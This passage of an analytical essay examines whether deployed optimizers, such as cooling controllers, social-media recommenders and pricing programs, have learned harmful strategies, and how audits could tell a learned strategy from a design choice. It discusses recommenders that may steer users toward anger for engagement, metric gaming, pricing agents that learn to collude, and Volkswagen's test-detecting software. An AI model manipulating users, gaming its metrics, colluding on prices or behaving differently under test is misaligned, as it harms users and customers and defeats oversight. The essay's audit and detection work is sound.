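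But the announcement never uses the term "reinforcement learning" and doesn't mention how far ahead the networks predict, so it isn't the public confirmation that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* requires. The survey counts the two buildings but evidently doesn't treat the word "similar" as confirmation for the data centers.

Whether a controller counts as reinforcement learning is partly a matter of definition. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) describes another Google controller, which manages temperature and airflow on a server floor. Despite the title, the abstract calls the system a reinforcement-learning agent. For counting silent systems, it would be more useful to know how far ahead they plan and whether they learn from the results of their own actions. Google announced that the plant controller's savings grow as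 data accumulate, which suggests that it does learn from new data.

Reports on more recent deployments give a fair amount of performance data but little about faults. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot that began in 2021. The controller trains in a physics-based simulation of a data center and then sets only the amount of air supplied to the servers. Meta reports that temperatures stayed within specification and plots a week of the controller's settings against the old controller's. Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (August 2026) reports that the approach has spread to the air-cooled data centers in the company's fleet. That article is a guest piece on Meta's site, written to promote its engineering, and it mentions no faults found by inspections.

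*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu et al., 2025) gives more detail about a commercial data center in China. The controller learned entirely from past records, then set fan speeds and water valves in two server rooms during 2024. The operator let it run only four of a room's cooling units at first, then six, then all ten or eleven. This was sensible, but the early stages were less informative than they might seem, because the old controllers on the other units could have compensated if the four learned units had cooled too little.

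| System | What it sets | Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 12 chiller plant settings | Tuned old program on alternate days | 9 and 13 percent less plant energy |
| Gasparik and colleagues | Data center cooling plant | Performance before the system took control | About 30 percent less energy per unit of cooling |
| Meta | One airflow setting | Old building controller | 20 percent less fan energy, 4 percent less water |
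| Zhan and colleagues | Fans and valves in server rooms | Old controllers on days with similar server load | 14 to 21 percent less cooling-unit energy per unit of server energy |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems, and a controller could hide different effects in each. Zhan and colleagues divide the energy used by the cooling units inside the room by the energy used by the servers. A controller could improve that ratio by slowing the fans and opening the water valves wider, which would shift more of the load to the chillers outside the room. The researchers anticipated this and penalized open valves in the reward. They expect the effect on the chillers to be small, but the published ratio can't be used to check this.

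The comparisons are also weaker than those in the two buildings. The 21 percent saving comes from comparing about a day in November with an afternoon in May when the old controllers were running. The researchers chose periods with similar server loads, but other conditions may have differed between May and November. Google's savings rose from 12 to about 30 percent over nine months, and the company did not explain in its announcement whether or how it adjusted for the seasons.

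Safety limits also work differently in the Chinese system. For a temperature $T$ and a threshold $\rho$, the reward subtracts a multiple of

$$\ln\left(1+e^{T-\rho}\right)$$

This penalty is 0.31 one degree below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 1.31 one degree above it. The penalty for overheating rises steeply, but a large enough energy saving could in principle outweigh it. Luo and colleagues avoided this design because they found it very hard to get people to assign a number to each violation.

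Zhan and colleagues observed no breach of the temperature limit in more than 2,000 hours of operation. This is evidence because the sensors were running and someone was checking for breaches. If each hour had the same independent chance of a breach, 2,000 hours without one would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a chance above about 0.15 percent per hour, or about 13 hours a year. But breaches would probably cluster in heat waves or equipment failures, so these hours are weaker evidence about those conditions unless they included some, and they do not measure the effects of wear.

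The review mentioned earlier concludes that evidence from deployments of learned cooling has lagged behind the sophistication of the algorithms. Evidence about misbehavior is even scarcer than evidence about energy savings, because most of the published measurements were designed to show savings. Luo and colleagues reported the faults they found to help other engineers, but a company that fixed similar faults without reporting them would leave the same public record as one that never looked.

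### Volkswagen and measurement from outside

Everything described so far depended on people with access to the plant. The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows what it can take for outsiders to detect misconduct in a machine. The carmaker's engine software kept nitrogen oxide emissions low in official laboratory tests but let them rise far above the legal limit on the road. People designed the software to do this, so the case is useful only as a test of the inspectors and is not evidence about what learning systems do.

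Volkswagen sold the cars in the United States from the 2009 model year. Regulators approved successive model years for about six years before the US Environmental Protection Agency made the violation public in September 2015. Repeating the official test would not have revealed the violation, because the software was designed to pass that test.

A small team at West Virginia University made the discovery while working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group. They fitted three diesel cars with portable equipment that sampled the exhaust and drove them on public roads in California. Of the three, the two Volkswagens emitted many times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The team published the results in 2014.

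Three cars were enough because the excess emissions were so large and appeared in normal driving. The team did not have to find an affected 1 percent among millions of users. It also had a legal limit to compare the readings with, and it could measure a car on a public road without Volkswagen's permission.

The high readings didn't establish the cause, however. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them, but emissions were still too high when California's regulator tested again. More than a year after the measurements were published, the company admitted that it had installed the software. If the software had been a trained network whose makers didn't know what it had learned, no one could have made that admission, and the regulators would have had to work out the cause themselves.

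The case is famous because outsiders succeeded, so it can't be used to estimate how often they do. The road equipment worked because the engine software had no influence over it and did not use its readings. A building owner could check an industrial controller in the same way, at low cost, by installing a few thermometers and power meters that feed neither the controller nor its training data. These would expose the faulty-sensor problem described above, in which every reading the controller receives looks correct while the water is too warm. Unlike the road tests, this check requires the owner's cooperation, because outsiders don't have access to the plant room.

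## Telling a learned strategy from a design decision

Volkswagen could confess because its people knew what the software did. Suppose instead that everyone agrees a recommender has made its users angrier, but its engineers don't know why. Someone has examined the records, recognized a problem and made it public. But nobody has detected a learned strategy, because the anger could also have come from the engineers' choices, the people writing the posts, or a mistake. Even a widely known harm can therefore be weak evidence about what optimizers learn.

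### Four explanations for one outcome

Take a feed that contains many more angry posts a year after a redesign.

| Explanation | How it would produce the anger | A change that should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| People chose the objective or its weights | Managers decide that a comment is worth many likes, and angry posts get comments | Lowering the weight on comments |
| The optimizer found an unintended route | Training rewards return visits, and the system learns that drawing people into arguments brings them back | Retraining without credit for later visits |
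| Users or producers adapted | Publishers notice which posts spread and write angrier ones | Restoring the earlier mix of posts and leaving the ranking alone |
| The system erred | A fault makes the model overestimate how many people will comment on angry posts | Fixing the fault, which should also raise engagement |

Misbehavior is strategic only if the optimizer found it as a way to improve the metric. The cooling model's failure to account for its own actions was an error, which doesn't improve the metric, because it made the controller worse at saving energy.

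Several explanations can be true at once. A careless weight can reward anger, a model can learn to spot angry posts, and publishers can then supply more of them. It's also hard to separate a bad objective from an unintended way of pursuing it, since people choose every optimizer's objective. One workable test is whether an engineer with the formula and accurate predictions could have worked out the behavior on paper. If so, the behavior came from the design, even if nobody foresaw it. If it depends on something the system learned in training about how its output changes people, it is a learned strategy. Metric gaming is often a borderline case, because an accurate predictor combined with a poor metric is enough to produce it.

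### Facebook's weights

In 2018, Facebook started ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions", a score intended to favor friends and family over media and brands. Narayanan, in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, pieced the formula together from the company's public descriptions and the documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021. A model predicts the probability $p_k$ of each type of interaction, such as a like, a comment or a reshare. The score is roughly

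$$a\sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

where $a$ is an adjustment for how close the user is to the person posting. The model learned the probabilities from data, but people set the weights $w_k$, and they counted a reshare as 30 likes.

An example with invented probabilities shows how much the ranking depended on the reshare weight. Suppose a family photo has a 10 percent chance of a like and a 0.1 percent chance of a reshare, while a divisive post has a 4 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reshare. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reshare has a weight of 30, the photo scores 0.13 and the divisive post 0.34. In 2020, Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5. With the same model and the same predictions, the photo would then score about 0.10 and the divisive post about 0.06, so the photo would rank higher.

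Facebook had realized in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. The weights explain much of why such posts were spreading. A model trained only to predict reshares accurately gets no direct reward for making them more common, so this explanation doesn't require the model to have learned to change people.

Producers adapted too. Narayanan quotes a former social media producer on how Fox News intentionally posted divisive material to attract comments, which he says it had long done. He also cites research finding that US politicians became less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. He suspects that the 2020 correction backfired as well, because the weight on comments stayed high and divisive posts reliably attract them, but he can't confirm this without more internal documents.

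A later episode is the best evidence that people were making the decisions. In early 2021, Facebook surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained a model to demote the bad ones. The first version succeeded, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker one. This is the slow outer loop described earlier, with a team keeping the version that did better on a business metric, in this case knowing what it was giving up.

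The Facebook case is therefore the simplest kind of metric gaming, and the public evidence points to a design decision. The documents explain why a ranking formula would favor divisive posts. They don't rule out an additional learned effect, because they don't include an experiment that separates the effect of the formula's weights from the effect of anything the system may have learned.

### Ads that skewed without anyone asking

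Outsiders came closer to isolating a cause in a study of Facebook's advertising. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested whether an ad could reach a skewed audience when the advertiser had asked for a broad one. They bought hundreds of ads for a little over \$8,500 and used Facebook's reports to see who received them.

Some of the skew came from the market. When the researchers ran the same ad for the same audience with different daily budgets, men made up more than 55 percent of viewers at the lowest budgets and less than 45 percent at the highest. This is probably because advertisers compete harder to reach women, so an advertiser with a small budget loses more of those auctions, which would happen even with a bidder that does no learning.

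To remove the market's influence, the researchers ran different ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so that all faced the same competition. An ad about bodybuilding still went to an audience that was more than 75 percent men, and one about cosmetics went to an audience that was more than 90 percent women. Replacing parts of the ads one at a time showed that the image mattered most.

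Viewers' reactions could have caused this if men clicked on the first few bodybuilding ads and the system then showed the ads to more men. Ali and colleagues tested this with images made 98 percent transparent, so that people saw a white square but the image data remained in the file. Among all US users, the audience was about 58 percent men for the invisible images that were stereotypically masculine and 44 percent for the feminine ones. Since viewers couldn't see any difference, their reactions to these ads couldn't explain the gap. Facebook's software must have been classifying the images and predicting who would find them relevant.

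The same thing happened with real job listings. With identical targeting, the audience was about 90 percent male for lumber job ads, 85 percent female for supermarket cashier ads, and 75 percent Black for taxi driver ads. Ali and colleagues caution that these results describe their own ads and that a skew isn't necessarily discrimination. A skew in job or housing ads might be illegal, though.

These experiments rule out the advertiser's targeting as the cause, and running the ads simultaneously rules out different levels of competition. The experiments do not show whether the system's predictions were accurate. In one test, the researchers swapped the two ads' images after six and a half hours. Within an hour the proportions of men and women had reversed, but neither sex's click rate had changed significantly. The system may have been acting on a stereotype that didn't match people's behavior,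 which would make part of the skew an error, or there may have been too few clicks to detect a real difference.

If the predictions were accurate, the system was doing what Facebook built it to do, which was to find people likely to respond. Nobody programmed it to treat lumber work as a man's job, so it presumably learned that association from data. The experiments are good evidence of this unwanted association. But a myopic predictor can learn it, and there is hardly any evidence that the system was steering people's interests to make later ads more profitable.

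### Twitter's long experiment

Twitter had what outsiders lack, a large group of people who had never used its personalized ranking. When the company introduced the ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of users on a chronological feed. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this group to study the reach of 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. For a party's tweets, they calculated

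$$\text{amplification}=\frac{\text{share of ranked-feed users reached}}{\text{share of chronological-feed users reached}}-1$$

A value of 100 percent means that the ranking doubled the party's reach. In Canada, the value was 43 percent for the Liberals and 167 percent for the Conservatives. In Britain, it was 112 percent for Labour and 176 percent for the Conservatives. The largest mainstream party of the right had a significantly higher value than its rival on the left in every country except Germany, where the difference wasn't statistically significant.

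That result doesn't fit Russell's story very well. Where far-left and far-right parties had many legislators, the ranking generally amplified them less than it amplified moderate parties. Among US news sources, however, it amplified partisan sources more than centrist ones under one of the two classifications the researchers used. Neither finding shows whether the people reading this material became more extreme, so the study doesn't refute Russell.

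The cause is harder to identify than the effect. When Huszár and colleagues looked at politicians individually, they found no statistically significant link between party and amplification. A party can still gain more in total if its politicians gain *different* readers. For example, if the ranking brings each of four politicians 100 extra readers, two from one party might gain the same 100 people, while two from the other gain separate groups. The first party's reach then grows by 100 and the second's by 200. The ranking has treated all four politicians alike, and the parties' gains differ because of whom each politician's readers also follow.

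The researchers also suggested that parties may use Twitter differently, which would be a case of producers adapting. They left the mechanism for others to study. This kind of holdout compares having the entire ranking system with having none, so it combines the effects of the objective, the learned model and everything people do in response. Users in the holdout also saw posts that people with ranked feeds had shared, which probably made the measured differences too small.

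Twitter had also used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking over the years, so the holdout was used both to measure the ranking and to select new versions of it. If that selection process had favored a hidden strategy, the comparison would have measured the strategy's effects without identifying it.

Later evidence is stronger on effects than on causes. The 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, described earlier, showed that the ranking changed people's opinions as well as what they saw, but not whether training had rewarded this. Twitter had by then published parts of its ranking code, but not the weights of its trained models. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the weights as the most important component for anyone checking for manipulation. Without the weights, a reader of the code can see what the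 system predicts and how it combines the predictions, but not what it has learned about any particular kind of post.

Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that recommenders have learned to promote anger and clickbait because both raise immediate engagement. They treat the fact that companies have had to demote such material as some evidence that real systems may have learned manipulative behavior, but acknowledge that network effects and supply and demand probably explain part of it. This is weak evidence of steering, because companies would also need to demote clickbait if a formula simply rewarded clicks and publishers wrote clickbait to get them.

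### Experiments that could decide

The most direct experiment is to retrain the system without future reward, which it would need to learn a strategy. A company would train one version as usual and another, with the same data and design, that is rewarded only for immediate engagement. It would then give both versions the same users' histories and compare their choices. If the two nearly always agree, including in situations where steering users would increase future reward, then future reward isn't responsible for the behavior.

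Training is partly random, so the company would need to train each version several times. If the ordinary and short-sighted versions choose different videos 12 percent of the time, but two ordinary runs differ 10 percent of the time, most of the disagreement between the versions is noise.

A real difference still wouldn't prove manipulation, because a system that values future engagement might only be exploring people's tastes or spreading good videos over a week. To isolate steering, the company could keep the future reward but train on a model of users whose tastes never change. Carroll and colleagues describe a related way to prevent manipulation, training a system as if its output had no influence on some part of the user. Used as a test, this approach comes close to Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploited tampering. If the system gives up early clicks to gain more later, but stops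 doing so when tastes are fixed, it was probably relying on changing those tastes. The test depends on an accurate model of users, and Carroll's earlier simulations showed that such models can be seriously misleading.

Setting future reward to zero would not remove the outer loop of A/B tests, so the company should also use a short-term metric to repeat the team's choices among models.

A second experiment changes how the system's actions affect the world. The idea comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton and colleagues, 2022), which, as Carroll and colleagues summarize it, defines an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The paper gives procedures for changing parts of a causal diagram and checking whether the system's behavior changes as it would if the system were maximizing its objective.

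In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated news feed, the recommender showed partisan users items from the other side, which made them more partisan. The researchers could test whether this was a learned strategy by changing the simulation so that those items made users *less* partisan, then retraining the recommender. It should stop showing the items if it had done so because polarized users clicked more later, but continue if the cause was a bug or a quota for balanced news.

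A company can change its product, even though it can't reverse how real people respond to politics. Suppose engineers suspect that a recommender picks certain videos because autoplay leads from them into long sessions. They could turn autoplay off for a random group of users and let a separate copy of the recommender keep learning from that group. If the copy starts recommending those videos less often, autoplay was part of the reason for choosing them. The copy has to keep learning because a frozen one might make the same choices even if those videos no longer led to long sessions.

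Adaptation shows that something is being optimized, which isn't necessarily bad. A good math tutor would also change its exercises if students began learning differently. Adaptation also doesn't show whether the model or the product team is responsible, because a team that adjusts weights after each A/B test will adapt too. The company could find out by freezing the team's weights while the model retrains, then freezing the model while the team adjusts the weights. A behavior that appears only while the model retrains came from the model's training.

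### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

An experiment might find that a recommender changes people's tastes to gain later engagement. Carroll and colleagues break the separate question of whether this is manipulation into four parts.

Analysts can check for an *incentive* by drawing a causal diagram like Kasirzadeh and Evans's and looking for a path from the system's actions to its reward that passes through the person's beliefs or tastes. They need a description of how the company trains the system, but not access to the system itself.

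*Intent* means that the system can be understood as planning or reasoning about how the behavior affects an objective. Ashton's definition, one of those Carroll and colleagues review, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. Foresight is the hardest of these to establish because many reinforcement learners have no explicit model of what will happen next, so there is no obvious place to look for a prediction. The adaptation experiment can avoid this problem because it tests what the system does and doesn't require finding a plan inside it.

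*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking them is an imperfect test, because they may misunderstand the system, and asking whether it influenced them can prompt a yes. *Harm* means that people are worse off than they would have been without the behavior, so a finding of harm depends on what the system is compared with. A recommender might look harmful compared with a chronological feed but not with a competitor's app.

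There is a reasonable case that the lumber ads involved incentive, covertness and harm. The system had an incentive to show the ads to people it expected to click. A woman who never saw them had no way of knowing what she had missed, and she may have lost a chance at a job. But the researchers did not claim that the system planned any of this, or test whether it did, and the behavior would be worth stopping either way.

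Strategic misbehavior, as defined at the start, requires more than an incentive but less than the foresight Ashton describes. The closest test for it is to retrain the system with the behavior's effect on others removed.

| Test | Who could run it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Matched ads with one difference | Any advertiser | An account and a few thousand dollars |
| Retraining without future reward | The company, or an auditor working inside it | Training code, logs, computing power and the record of how the team chose among models |
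| Changing what actions lead to | Researchers in a simulation, or the company with live users | A copy that keeps learning, and control over the product |
| Checking for an incentive | Outsiders | An accurate account of the objective, the horizon and the selection process |
| Measuring covertness and harm | Outsiders in part, the company more fully | Surveys, and a randomly assigned comparison group |

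The experiments that would best identify a learned strategy need the company's cooperation. Carroll and colleagues observe that companies rarely let researchers study deployed recommenders, since the findings could damage the companies' reputations. Companies could run these experiments themselves, but a company that found manipulation might not want to publish the result.

### What the addiction trials asked

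Litigation might make up for some of this, because courts can force companies to hand over evidence. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, knew the designs were dangerous and failed to warn users (Duffy, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, 2026). The jury awarded \$6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used the platforms since childhood. Both companies deny that their products are addictive. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta has appealed.

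Geo News' *US jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* (2026) explains that the woman's lawyers focused on how the companies had designed the platforms rather than on what other users had posted, which made it harder for the companies to avoid liability. The features she blamed included autoplay and recommendation algorithms. The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) describes internal documents that her lawyers showed the jury, in which Meta executives discussed attracting and keeping children and teenagers. These documents are strong evidence of what people at Meta wanted, but not of what a ranking model learned.

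A plaintiff who builds her case this way has little reason to look for a learned strategy, because she has to show what the company designed and what it knew. An email in which a manager approves a harmful feature helps show both, but proof that a model had found a harmful strategy nobody knew about might weaken the claim that the company knew. The defendant has even less reason to look. It could argue that nobody foresaw what the algorithm would learn, but it would be admitting that the algorithm learned something harmful, and the jury might ask why nobody had checked.

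The design framing could encourage a search by raising that last question. Lawyers could argue that a careful company tests a long-horizon recommender for steering before giving it to children. If courts accepted that argument, companies would have a reason to run the experiments and keep the results. But autoplay and endless scrolling are much easier to explain to a jury than steering, and they are present regardless of what the algorithm has learned.

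In August 2026, Meta settled with the attorneys general of most states for up to \$17 billion and admitted no wrongdoing. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that the terms include an independent auditor with "expansive access to information and resources". The auditor could in principle ask for a retraining experiment, if the parties interpret that access to include one and if anybody thinks to ask. They may not, since the lawsuit was about features and disclosures.

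Meta (2026) announced that the settlement will also let teenagers turn off autoplay and choose a feed without personalized recommendations. This changes what the recommender's actions lead to, much as the second experiment would, but not at random. Teenagers who turn off autoplay, or whose parents do it for them, probably differ from those who leave it on. Meta could get a much clearer answer by randomly varying when it reminds teenagers about the new settings, then comparing the groups.

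### If the company is responsible either way

The distinction matters, even though a teenager who can't sleep is equally badly off whether the cause was a weight in a formula or a learned strategy, and the company built and profited from the system in both cases. Carroll and colleagues, who want to measure intent in AI systems, insist that doing so doesn't excuse the designers.

The cause doesn't change who is responsible, but it does affect the remedy. If the only problem is a bad weight that the company chose, the company can change it. If a system has learned to keep people upset because that brings them back, lowering the reward for one kind of angry post may only lead it to upset them in another way. The company would need to change the training reward or how it selects models, and check the system's behavior again after each retraining.

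The cause also determines what we can learn from a case about other optimizers. If Facebook's divisive posts came from a weight of 30 that people chose, we mostly learn about how people choose metrics. If the system had instead learned to make its users more argumentative, the case would be the confirmed example of steering that neither side of the original dispute could produce, and we should be more suspicious of systems with longer horizons and better training. Disputes over whether pricing programs have learned to collude depend on the same distinction.

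Labeling every harm "the algorithm" therefore overstates how often people have caught optimizers learning bad strategies. Labeling every harm "design" understates how often it may have happened. Suppose the public record contained 20 well-documented harms, each with a plausible design explanation and no experiment to test it. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of also involving a learned strategy, the chance that at least one did would be

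$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

The 5 percent is invented, and similar companies' cases wouldn't be independent. But the calculation shows that a learned strategy could already be on record under another name, even if none has been confirmed. The harms would have passed every step except attribution, and looking for more harms of the same kind would not help attribute them.

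## Pricing algorithms, where public data let outsiders look

Researchers who study pricing programs have the same dispute over whether strategies were learned or designed by people, but outsiders have had much better records of pricing. Since August 2013, German gas stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time. Pricing software spread through the market in 2017, and economists could compare each station's prices before and after without access to the software.

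Pricing algorithms are suspected of learning to keep prices above the competitive level. A seller may welcome this, so under the definition used here it is misbehavior only if the seller would reject it, perhaps for fear of regulators. In either case, customers pay more and outsiders have the same difficulty finding out why.

### Two ways for two stations to overcharge

Suppose two gas stations face each other across a road and, to keep the arithmetic simple, their fuel costs them nothing. When one charges $p$ and the other charges $r$, the first sells

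$$q=12-2p+r$$

units a day. If its rival charges 4, a station earns most by charging 4 as well. Two stations that each look only at today's profit therefore end up at 4, the competitive price, and earn 32 a day each. At 6, the price that a single owner of both stations would choose, each would earn 36. But either one could then cut its price to 4.5 and earn 40.5 that day, leaving the other with 27.

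The threat of retaliation can keep the price at 6. Suppose any cut leads both stations to charge 4 for the next two days before returning to 6, and each day's profit counts for 5 percent less than the previous day's. A station that cuts its price gains 4.5 at once but then loses 4 on each of the next two days, a total of about 7.4 after discounting, so the cut reduces its total profit. A learning algorithm could discover this by trial and error, provided its training takes into account how today's price affects tomorrow's profit.

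The stations could also reach a price of 6 by mistake. Suppose each program estimates how its sales respond to its own price and ignores the other station's price. If the two programs happened to raise and lower their prices together while collecting data, each station would lose only one unit of sales for every unit it added to its price, because its rival's increase would send some customers back. Each program would then estimate that $q=12-p$ and calculate that the best price is 6. Either station could earn more by cutting its price alone, but neither program has tried that.

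Someone who only sees two stations charging 6 can't tell which of these happened.

### What the simulated sellers did

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple programs would learn to keep prices high without being told to and without communicating. Two identical sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit, simultaneously chose from 15 prices, which ranged from just below the competitive price (about 1.47) to just above the monopoly price (about 1.92).

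Both sellers' pricing programs used Q-learning, like the simulated news recommender that polarized its users. Each program's input was the last price each seller had charged, one of 225 possible pairs. The program usually chose the price with the highest estimated long-run profit, but sometimes picked one at random, less and less often as training went on. A session ended once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

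The researchers measured the result by

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^{N}}{\pi^{M}-\pi^{N}}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi^N$ is the profit at competitive prices and $\pi^M$ is the profit at monopoly prices. Across a wide range of settings for learning and exploration, $\Delta$ was between 70 and 90 percent. In the version they studied most closely it was 85 percent with two sellers, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

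To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period and let the other respond as it had learned. The other program cut its price too, and after a short price war both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. Starting from a price of 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13 percent, almost regardless of the size of the forced cut, and the program that cut first lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit. When the forced cut was the one that would have earned the most in the short run, it was unprofitable overall in more than 95 percent of cases.

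Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to reward high prices and punish price cuts, which is what economists usually mean by collusion. Two other results support this conclusion. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't punish price cuts, earned profits close to the competitive level. Profits also fell when the researchers made the programs give less weight to future profits.

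However, training in the simulations took 850,000 periods on average at middling settings, which would be more than 230 years for a station that changed its price ten times a day. Prices began to rise much earlier, but Calvano and colleagues call the time scale an open issue. It is also unclear whether companies use anything like these programs. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in real pricing.

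### Whether threats kept the prices high

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and found similar prices and the same price war after a forced cut. They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, and in 960 of the pairs the rival's price dropped as it had after a cut. A punishment rule could in principle react to any change, but punishing a seller for moving toward the monopoly price doesn't discourage undercutting.

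The return to high prices also had a simpler explanation. In 914 of the pairs, all 225 situations eventually led to the same price or the same repeating cycle of prices, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then froze each program and calculated the most profitable plan for competing against it. On average, that plan earned 17.5 percent more than the program's actual partner did. A single price cut followed by a return to the old strategy lost money in 92 percent of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but a seller that kept deviating could earn much more. The high prices lasted because neither program had tried the more profitable plans.

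The two teams disagree about how close the programs came to playing optimally. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions, each program was playing a best response to the other at the prices the programs reached. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only one such pair among their 1,024. They attribute the difference mainly to which deviations each team checked, since their own calculation let a seller leave the usual prices and keep deviating. They had also trained most pairs for a fixed number of steps. Retraining five pairs under the original stopping rule reduced the available gain to 10.4 percent, but that is too few pairs to settle its size. The drop after a price *increase* is better supported, because Epivent and Lambin had already found it in the same simulated market.

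The programs had learned to keep prices high only with the partners they had trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs and stopped them from learning further, the average price fell from 67 percent to 13 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In a similar, earlier experiment by Calvano and colleagues, the programs kept learning after the swap, and high profits partly returned after tens of thousands more periods.

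Other researchers have produced high prices with programs that could not have learned a threat. According to Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Abada and Lambin showed that seemingly collusive prices can come from poor exploration rather than sophistication. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), learners with too little memory to encode threats reached high prices only when their exploration was limited. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* recounts that even Q-learners stopped showing the effect when they did enough random exploration. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that a much simpler program, which estimates demand and then picks the best price for that estimate, can also systematically overcharge. The two mistaken gas stations above are a simplified example of this.

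Prices can be high even if no seller makes a mistake. Suppose one station commits to a fixed price and the other learns its best reply. If the first charges about 4.29, the second will earn most by charging about 4.07. Both prices are above the competitive level of 4 and both stations earn more than 32, although neither threatens the other. The increase here is small, but it can be large in other markets. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) summarizes a result in which one seller uses a *no-regret* learner, which over time earns about as much as it would have by always charging the best single price. If the other seller maximizes its own revenue, prices end up near the monopoly level.

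A pricing program may keep prices high because it has learned a strategy for discouraging a rival's price cuts, or because it has never tried a lower price, an error that happens to be profitable. A company that compares pricing programs by profit would keep either one. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) warns that tests designed to find punishment of price cuts can miss high prices that persist without it.

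### Gas stations under compulsory reporting

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), studied real prices using a database of every retail gas station in Germany from January 2016 to December 2018. The authorities had made price reporting compulsory because they were worried about tacit collusion and high prices. They pass the reported prices to apps and navigation systems so that drivers can find cheap fuel.

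The records did not show which stations used pricing software, and nobody disclosed it, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in pricing behavior. In the working paper, they measured how often each station changed its price per day, how large the changes were, and how fast it responded to a rival. For each measure, they found the week when the station's behavior changed most clearly. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. Most breaks came in mid-2017, when the software is thought to have become widely available.

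Two of the researchers summarized a later version in a short article with the same title (Clark and Ershov 2023). By then the team was using four measures, having dropped the size of price changes and added responses to crude oil prices and to local weather. They classified about 20 percent of stations as adopters, down from about 30 percent in the working paper.

Stations that adopted the software might have differed from other stations. An owner may buy software because business is changing, and a simple comparison would then attribute the effects of that change to the software. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. If headquarters subsidizes software for the whole brand, that decision shouldn't depend on conditions at any one station.

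They still had to separate weaker competition from better forecasting, since software that predicts demand well could raise profits without affecting rivals. They compared stations that had no competitor in their ZIP code with stations that did. In the working paper, adoption raised margins by about 9 percent overall, but margins didn't change significantly at stations with no competitor. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted the software. When both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents per liter, or about 38 percent, and prices rose by 4 cents.

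This pattern is the strongest part of the study, because better forecasting should also have helped lone stations and single adopters facing a rival without the software, yet neither group gained. A driver filling a 50-liter tank where both stations had adopted the software would have paid about €2 more, which is hard to notice when fuel prices change several times a day. Researchers detected the effect only by comparing thousands of stations.

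The estimates changed as the work developed. In the first version, from 2020, Assad, Clark and colleagues estimated that margins rose 28 percent in two-station areas. Clark and Ershov gave almost 40 percent for areas with two or three stations, and MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gave 30 percent when it announced a talk by Ershov. The final article, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), has the original title, and its abstract still reports the main result, that margins in these small markets rose only where every station had adopted a pricing algorithm.

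### What the gasoline study leaves open

The study provides good evidence that a change in pricing technology weakened competition. Its evidence on which stations had changed their technology is weaker. A station that suddenly responds faster to its rival may have bought software, or the two may have begun competing differently for some other reason, which could itself change margins. The added measures for oil prices and weather help because they don't depend on rivals. Using brands to predict adoption also has a weakness, since a headquarters that introduced software might have changed its pricing policy at the same time.

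It is harder to tell whether the programs learned to coordinate. In the working paper, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in an area had adopted pricing programs, and the researchers interpreted the delay as time the programs spent learning. Where both had adopted them, a station was also more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to respond to an increase. The researchers suggest that the programs had learned that undercutting isn't profitable when the rival follows at once.

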